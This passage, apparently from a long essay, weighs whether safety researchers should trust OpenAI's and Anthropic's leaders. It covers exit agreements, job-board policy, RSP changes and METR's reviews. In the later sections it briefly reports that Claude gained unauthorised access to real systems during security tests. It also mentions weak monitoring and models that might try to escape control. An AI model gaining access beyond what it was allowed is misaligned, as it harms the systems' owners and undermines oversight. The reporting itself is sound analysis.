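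The exit agreements raised a problem for every role, including security. Habryka argued that they had harmed OpenAI's own safety staff as well as outsiders. Elizabeth said a job board shouldn't host a company that had used earned pay as leverage against its staff. Kaufman answered that an employer can treat staff badly and still offer work that matters, and that new recruits, unlike earlier ones, knew about the agreements. Elizabeth replied that candidates can at least see low pay in advance, whereas OpenAI had misled people about material facts of the job. Kaufman is right that candidates can now prepare for these agreements, but Elizabeth's point still applies to any term they haven't thought to ask about.

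Barnes kept the listings but changed the text beside them. By 8 August, the text described opportunities at OpenAI as "posted", no longer as "recommended". It also pointed readers to concerns about doing harm at a frontier company and noted concerns about OpenAI's "HR practices". Raemon called the changes an improvement.

### Who vouches for a safety role?

Barnes's policy works only if he can tell a safety role from a capabilities job with a safety title. In the LessWrong discussion of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Elizabeth asked how he did this and concluded from his replies that the answer was "we trust OpenAI to tell us". She thought that trust was unjustified, given what the company had hidden from its staff and board.

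Raemon questioned one of the listed jobs, a research post in Alignment Science. The duties included writing code to train models and running experiments, and OpenAI advertised for people who wanted to "push the frontiers of what state-of-the-art language models can accomplish". Raemon thought there was about a 60% chance that it was really a capabilities role. Barnes relied on the team's stated purpose, which was to keep AI systems following human intent even once people could no longer supervise them directly. He said he had already left out some OpenAI jobs because he doubted that they focused on safety. He would stop listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote the team's goal to focus less on safety.

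Barnes himself said the crux was that he did not expect the team descriptions to be "straightforward lies". Raemon answered that the compute promise was close to one, and that it concerned what a safety job at OpenAI would involve, which was the point in dispute. Raemon had also cited the company's decision to relax its ban on military use, but struck that out after Habryka pointed out that OpenAI had never promised to keep the ban.

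Raemon also argued that a company may sincerely but wrongly believe that making today's models better behaved will teach it how to control much more capable ones. It is hard for outsiders to tell such mistaken research from research that works, or from product work that someone has called alignment for publicity. So even after carefully checking a company's honesty, a candidate would still need an independent view of its research.

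On LessWrong, Elizabeth put the chance that OpenAI had any genuine safety role at about zero. She counted a role as genuine only if any qualified person in it would advance safety faster than capabilities. Another commenter was 55% confident that a role OpenAI called "safety" had much to do with existential safety, and 25% confident that it would do more good than harm in that area.

The main reply to Elizabeth appears to have come from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, since she later credited a user called Buck with clarifying her thinking. He found it "pretty implausible" that people who took safety research jobs would end up on other tasks. He pointed to two recent OpenAI papers, one on sparse autoencoders (a method for finding recognisable concepts inside a model) and one on scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check). He said both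 were obviously attempts at safety research, and that people who joined to do such work had basically not been moved to other work against their will.

Elizabeth then narrowed her claim. She had been conflating research useful to the field with research that makes OpenAI's own products safer. She still thought OpenAI would not slow down for safety, and gave less than a 5% chance that it would cut production by even 20% for that reason. But she accepted that it might fund theoretical work that others could use.

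She also described how a safety researcher can end up doing capabilities work without being ordered to. A manager can propose a series of borderline projects, each with some arguable benefit for safety, and a new engineer can only refuse so many. Elizabeth had a friend who left OpenAI believing the work had been good alignment research, but who was aghast a few months later at concerns the friend had previously dismissed. Another commenter had heard of safety staff facing heavy pressure to make their work useful for products.

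These are second-hand stories, but 80,000 Hours has heard similar ones. Its guide mentions companies that suggested other roles to people who had applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk. It also advises employees to notice and act if their role changes and no longer has the effect they wanted.

The superalignment team's experience fits Shlegeris's account better than Elizabeth's original one. Its members did do safety research, but by their account the company didn't give them enough resources. A candidate for a similar job at OpenAI should therefore worry less that the research won't be real than that the company will give it too little compute or ignore the results. Being ignored is tolerable for a researcher whose work is useful once published, but not for one whose plan depends on changing what OpenAI releases.

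### What could restore trust

Raemon wanted to leave OpenAI a way to regain trust, but found it hard to describe one. Raemon thought an apology from Altman would mean little. A new superalignment team or a promise to cooperate with regulation would also mean little, because the company could do the minimum needed to look good. Raemon wanted OpenAI to make sacrifices it would be very unlikely to make if it were only using safety researchers for its reputation.

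The clearest example was Altman's departure, which Raemon recognised was not going to happen. Short of that, Raemon would reconsider somewhat if other senior leaders, such as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, or new board members stated plainly how the company had broken its commitments and manipulated people with the exit agreements, and held Altman, and in some cases themselves, accountable. They would also have to show that they took existential risk seriously as a technical matter, by identifying what would change their plans for building larger models and making it part of the company's decisions. Otherwise, the best Raemon hoped for was arm's-length bargaining over specific deals, in which both sides openly accepted that they could not trust each other.

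Raemon was right to discount announcements, given what happened to the last one. But nearly all of these conditions are about leaders, and a candidate for one job may need less. If a team has had its compute for two years and publishes what it finds, a researcher can reasonably join it without believing that Altman has changed. Individuals can also make specific deals of the kind Raemon describes, provided they get the terms in writing.

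### Later evidence on OpenAI's safety roles

In a 2026 exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, roon, the researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, described these jobs. Asked whether people on the team spent much of their time on what most would call existential safety, roon answered, "No more or less than the original superalignment team", and gave examples: looking for deceptive behaviour in models, training them to confess to misconduct, and supervising their chains of thought, the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. According to roon, OpenAI usually dissolves teams for reasons that have more to do with people than with the team's function.

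Mowshowitz did not dispute that this work exists. He doubted its value for controlling much more capable models, but he had the same doubts about the original team's work, and he could accept roon's comparison if that team was "always fake in that sense". He also thought OpenAI spent too little on alignment, even from a purely commercial standpoint. He and roon disagree mostly about which research will work. A candidate who thinks supervising chains of thought is promising can accept most of Mowshowitz's criticism of Altman and still want the job.

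Other evidence is less encouraging. When Farrow and Marantz asked to interview OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told them that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Mowshowitz has some sympathy for the representative, since "existential safety" is not a standard term. Even so, the answers are hard to reconcile with roon's description. roon is better placed to know what the team does each day, but Altman and his executives have more say over whether it keeps its compute.

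OpenAI has also been willing to pay for safety staff. Gizmodo's *‘This Will Be a Stressful Job’* covers OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year, to lead a programme within the department that builds safeguards for its models. Preparedness, which tracks catastrophic risks from frontier models, was one of the teams whose jobs Barnes had defended in 2024. The salary suggests that OpenAI wanted someone capable, but is a small expense for such a company. It would be more useful to know whether the person hired can delay a release, and what happened the last time someone in the job tried to.

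### What 80,000 Hours lists now, and what candidates can check

*All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies* describes the job board's more recent policy. The board does not post capabilities roles at frontier companies, and it aims to list only jobs that can contribute meaningfully to safety. It would not post a job it considered harmful in the hope that an applicant would do less damage than someone else, or a job that a person would have to do badly in order to do good. Barnes admits that the board makes mistakes and asks readers to report jobs that are about safety in name only.

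80,000 Hours still says that a job at a frontier AI company is the best option for some of its readers and could be extremely harmful for others. It gives little weight to the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. A company that makes an offer presumably expects the candidate to do better work than the next person on its list, and in a harmful role, better work would do more harm.

A candidate should still check the particular job, and can start with Barnes's test of whether the team's publications from the past year match the description in the advertisement. Former members of the team can say how much compute it received and how often managers moved people to product work, though the candidate should first ask whether they are free to criticise the company.

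The company's record also suggests questions to settle before signing. Who can reassign the researcher, and can the researcher refuse? Can the team publish results that embarrass the company? What will the company ask people to sign when they leave, and can it exclude them from share sales? Since OpenAI's joining papers gave earlier recruits little warning of the exit terms, a candidate should ask to see the exit documents and have a lawyer read them. The candidate should give no weight to an important promise that the company won't put in writing.

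## The same test applied to Anthropic, and the case for relying on governance

Many people who lost faith in OpenAI's leaders, including Leike and Markov, ended up at Anthropic, where Dario Amodei is chief executive. Anyone who turns down OpenAI because of its leaders' record should judge Anthropic's by the same standard. In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, who writes about the risks of AI, published a long attempt to do this. He concluded that Anthropic was untrustworthy, though he thought the other frontier companies were worse.

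### Anthropic's secret agreements

Anthropic is easiest to compare with OpenAI on its treatment of departing staff. In July 2024, weeks after OpenAI gave up its exit agreements, Oliver Habryka said he had private information that Anthropic had used something similar. He said it had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity, which had been the most coercive part of OpenAI's practice.

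Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, confirmed much of this. The company had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people raising safety concerns.

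The difference over equity matters a lot, because someone who refused to sign at Anthropic gave up only severance pay. A startup founder said the severance templates he had received from an investor and a law firm both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. Anthropic also seems to have used the agreements less widely, since at least one person who left in 2023 was never offered one. But the effect on outsiders was similar, because they couldn't tell which former employees were free to speak.

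In his statement, McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this "a straightforward lie", and the researcher Neel Nanda said that his own agreement had very explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence. Nanda added that McCandlish might not have known. Anthropic then said it had not meant to deny that such agreements existed, and it released Nanda from his agreement entirely.

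Altman also said he had not known about the terms, and the evidence against him is stronger, because Vox published papers he had signed. Still, Anthropic was already removing its terms in June and told the public only after Habryka had spoken. Withholding that information was a failure of candour at a time when the industry was discussing exactly this practice.

### Samin's other charges

Samin's most serious charge is that Anthropic's leaders led people to believe it would not push the frontier. They understood that it would build powerful models for safety research but release them only after a competitor had something as good, so that rivals had no extra reason to hurry. Samin says two early investors had that impression, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The writer Gwern described hearing much the same from Amodei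 in October 2022. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed its peers on most common tests.

Nobody has produced a written promise. Some Anthropic employees told Raemon that this had been a rough strategy and "never an explicit commitment". Samin accepts that Gwern may not have understood it as one. Samin also deleted a quotation attributed to an employee after learning that it was someone else's recollection of a conversation.

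Raemon listed possible explanations, from investors reading too much into Amodei's words to Amodei lying, and argued that a candidate doesn't need to know which is right. If Amodei can leave well-informed people with a false impression, even by accident, then feeling reassured after talking to him is weak evidence. One commenter thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, but wrote that its leaders had been "either dishonest or negligently-bad-at-self-modeling" about whether they would. That seems fair. OpenAI's compute pledge was worse in one respect, because OpenAI published a number that people could plan around.

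Samin's second charge concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which Anthropic sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. He documents several weakened commitments:

- In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. It later dropped the promise without listing the change.
- It had also promised to define its tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It removed this in October 2024 without saying so, then acknowledged it in the notes to the next version, which gave the wrong date for the change.
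- In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its security standard. The standard no longer covered theft by employees who had any access to systems that process model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The third version of the policy, published in early 2026, went further and dropped the original promise to stop training more capable models whenever the required safeguards were not ready. Anthropic announced and explained the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers further changes, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop biological and chemical weapons.

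A company can change a policy without deceiving anyone. Dropping the promise to pause was the largest change, but people could read about it and leave, or decline to join. Silently removing the earlier, less important promise to plan for a pause was less candid, because people went on relying on a commitment that no longer existed. Either way, a candidate should treat the RSP as a description of what Anthropic currently intends, and not take a job because of a particular clause in it.

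The third charge is about lobbying. In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that the law should require testing and audits of AI models during training. The next year Anthropic opposed parts of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made the largest developers write safety plans and follow them. It objected to a new state agency and wanted the state to be able to sue only once serious harm had happened or was imminent. By Samin's count, the legislature granted five of Anthropic's nine requests in full and three in part, but Anthropic still did not formally support the bill. Samin says Anthropic was trying to kill the bill. A defender of Anthropic replied that this was false, and that the company had wanted to replace a strong bill that could not become law with a weaker one that could. The governor vetoed the bill.

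Someone can sincerely favour regulation and dislike a particular bill, so most of this is weak evidence about honesty. But Jack Clark, another co-founder, made a misleading statement about New York's RAISE Act. He wrote that its fines were "a real risk to smaller companies", but the bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. This is the easiest of Samin's examples to check.

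Samin also reports, from an unnamed source, that in December 2024 Clark urged a congressman to support a federal law overriding state AI rules. A commenter objected that nobody could judge this without knowing what the congressman already planned. In 2026 a draft federal bill leaked from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. So by then the company was willing to accept the loss of state laws in exchange for a federal one, but that doesn't show what Clark said in 2024.

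### Replies to Samin

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" but advised people to use Samin's post as a collection of links and ignore most of the story around them. He thought "untrustworthy" meant little without a comparison to other AI companies, or to companies in general. He also said outsiders underestimate how easily a broadly trustworthy leader can let some things slip. When Samin asked for a specific fault, Ngo cited the claim that Anthropic was as focused on commercial products as OpenAI. Readers couldn't tell whether Samin had based that on staff numbers and computing power or merely on both companies selling products. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, which if anything gave him a reason to welcome criticism of Anthropic.

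Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on Anthropic's alignment team, disputed the evidence more directly. He said he had a lot of non-public information pointing the other way, and that some of Samin's material came from people he knew had lied about Anthropic before. He agreed with some of the facts but strongly disagreed with Samin's framing, and he still thought even non-safety jobs there were a great way to contribute to AI safety. One reader reasonably complained that this amounted to asking people to defer to his judgement. But Samin also relied on unnamed sources for his new allegations, so an outsider should give most weight to the policy documents and public statements, which anyone can read.

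An OpenAI employee said he was glad Anthropic existed and thought many criticisms of both companies came from naive expectations. Another commenter answered that some industries do meet a higher standard. Financial auditing firms protect their reputation for care because a firm that breaks clients' trust can quickly go bankrupt, a penalty AI companies don't yet face.

A reader named Lucie suggested that people at Anthropic should keep two possibilities in mind. Either its leaders were still pursuing the mission and had good reasons for each surprising decision, or they had abandoned it and were using their persuasiveness and private information to keep the staff's support. Another commenter found the second possibility "extremely implausible", partly because a conspiracy would be hard to keep up at a company that employs so many people who had left OpenAI in protest over this kind of behaviour.

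The same commenter described a subtler danger in which well-meaning leaders hold biased beliefs about what is best for the mission, or report events selectively without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. Employees who care less about the mission can also act without enough supervision, and in a large organisation things go wrong without any one person being at fault. Samin said this was closer to his own view than Lucie's version was.

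If this is the real danger, a candidate learns little by asking whether Amodei is sincere. Another commenter, who thought Anthropic's staff trusted their leaders too much, expected the company to keep building more powerful models despite ambiguous evidence of misalignment, because its leaders worried less about the problem. The commenter added that this had "nothing to do with whether they're honest."

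### Joining despite doubts

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk for years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in the same month Samin's post appeared, to help shape the character of its AI model, Claude. In an essay about the move, he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and said that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He still had those worries when he joined, but he thought a person could do good inside a company whose overall effect was in doubt, so his main consideration was what his own work would change.

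This is the argument from roles again, made by someone who thinks the stakes are extreme. The argument is weaker for Carlsmith's job than for information security, because work on Claude's character helps only if Anthropic keeps acting on it, and a more appealing Claude also brings in customers. Someone following his example would need to decide in advance what would show that the bet had failed.

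Hatfield-Dodds did that. He wrote down conditions for quitting before he joined, and added others as new issues came up. He has published a sample:

- He comes to think that Anthropic is bad for the world on balance.
- Anthropic abolishes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, without a good replacement.
- It commits a severe or wilful violation of the RSP, or misleads the public about it.
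- He loses trust in the integrity of its leaders.

He also promised himself not to count his pay or his pledged donations as reasons to stay or keep quiet.

Conditions like these protect an employee from adjusting to each small disappointment, but only if the employee can tell when a condition has been met. After the third version of the RSP, a commenter asked Hatfield-Dodds what would count as a violation if Anthropic could rewrite any part that became too burdensome. Another said that Anthropic's leaders had already misled the public and their own staff about the RSP, somewhat wilfully, by leaving a convenient misconception uncorrected. Two of the four conditions depend entirely on Hatfield-Dodds's overall opinion of the company, which is what is most likely to drift after years among colleagues who believe in it. A candidate writing a similar list would do better to include events with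 dates and numbers, such as a team receiving less than half its promised compute for six months.

### Recent words and actions

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine some of its claims. In May the evaluation group METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which had judged the risk of catastrophe to be very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

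In October, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

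Those examples matter for candour because, whatever Anthropic's reasons for leaving them out, people who had only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues reported that it had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions. A company interested only in looking good would probably have used that right. The public report also contained unflattering material. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for disclosing alarming things it did not have to, and one of the incidents he discussed involved unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

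On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model so that it could improve security and alignment. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

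That estimate measures the delay's effect on the world, not what Anthropic gave up. Waiting six weeks to start the next model sets a company back in a close race, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than another essay would be. But Anthropic had also filed in October to sell shares to the public, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #192*, and a reputation for caution may be valuable to it. The delay also followed a rapid acceleration. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported early that month that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. The delay is therefore some evidence of sincerity, but it should count for very little as a slowdown.

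On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on OpenAI's behalf that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. If every company accepted the proposal and someone enforced it, it could matter far more than a six-week delay at one company. But it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's leaders than the delay, because it requires nothing of OpenAI until others sign. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded within days by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate, but he warned that perplexity would be easy to game.

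OpenAI has also taken steps that required more sacrifice. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that both companies reported slowing reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from rewards, after a series of incidents with misaligned models. A candidate who gives Anthropic credit for its delay should also give OpenAI credit for this slowdown.

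### What governance can and cannot replace

Samin said he hoped his post would encourage "governance that would not be dependent on trustworthy leadership to work". There is a case for such governance even when leaders are honest, because they can still be wrong, and the company can replace them with less honest people. A candidate who relies on rules and outside checks is less exposed to both risks.

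Outside review can uncover problems that a leader's good character would not. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Its staff came across that set in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident. Honest staff could have made the original omission, and preparing to show the material to an outside group was enough to reveal it.

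Since October, METR has had much closer access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have workspace and equipment at the company. They can compare Anthropic's public statements with what they learn from its systems and staff, which ordinary candidates can't do, however well they judge people.

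But readers still have to take a good deal on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose this and to state its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can see that METR disagrees with Anthropic on an important point, but they cannot fully check who is right.

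Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR is too small for the job, that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The objection about authority is the most serious, because METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing bad news but can't stop a training run. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest, though, that the social ties have not made it simply compliant.

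Cotra, who works with METR, worries instead that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and that scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. She thinks evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators too. By that standard, Anthropic's redactions are a problem even if each one is justified, because they leave outside scientists with less evidence.

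The power to stop Anthropic's leaders formally belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose shares entitle it to appoint a majority of the board. Hatfield-Dodds says Anthropic consults the trustees on changes to the RSP and sends them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. He sees the trust as a legally binding backstop in case shareholders' interests start to crowd out the mission. Samin points out that Anthropic's agreement with its investors is not public, so outsiders can't be sure that directors appointed by the trust could fire the chief executive. Candidates can now look for an answer in the filing for the company's share sale, which describes how the company is controlled.

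Even a clear legal power to dismiss a leader might not be enough. OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they had not persuaded the staff and could not keep him out. A critic of Anthropic's trust fears something similar there, because employees are loyal to Amodei and the trustees work part-time. The critic suggested that the trust employ someone on Anthropic's alignment team whom the company could not fire. Amodei could also tell his staff that he would not manoeuvre against a board that tried to remove him, and that they should not help anyone who did.

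Either step would make the trust's formal power easier to use in a crisis. The same critic currently considers Anthropic the best governed of the companies trying to build AGI. That judgment rests mainly on a favourable view of Amodei and his colleagues, based partly on private knowledge, and not on the trust.
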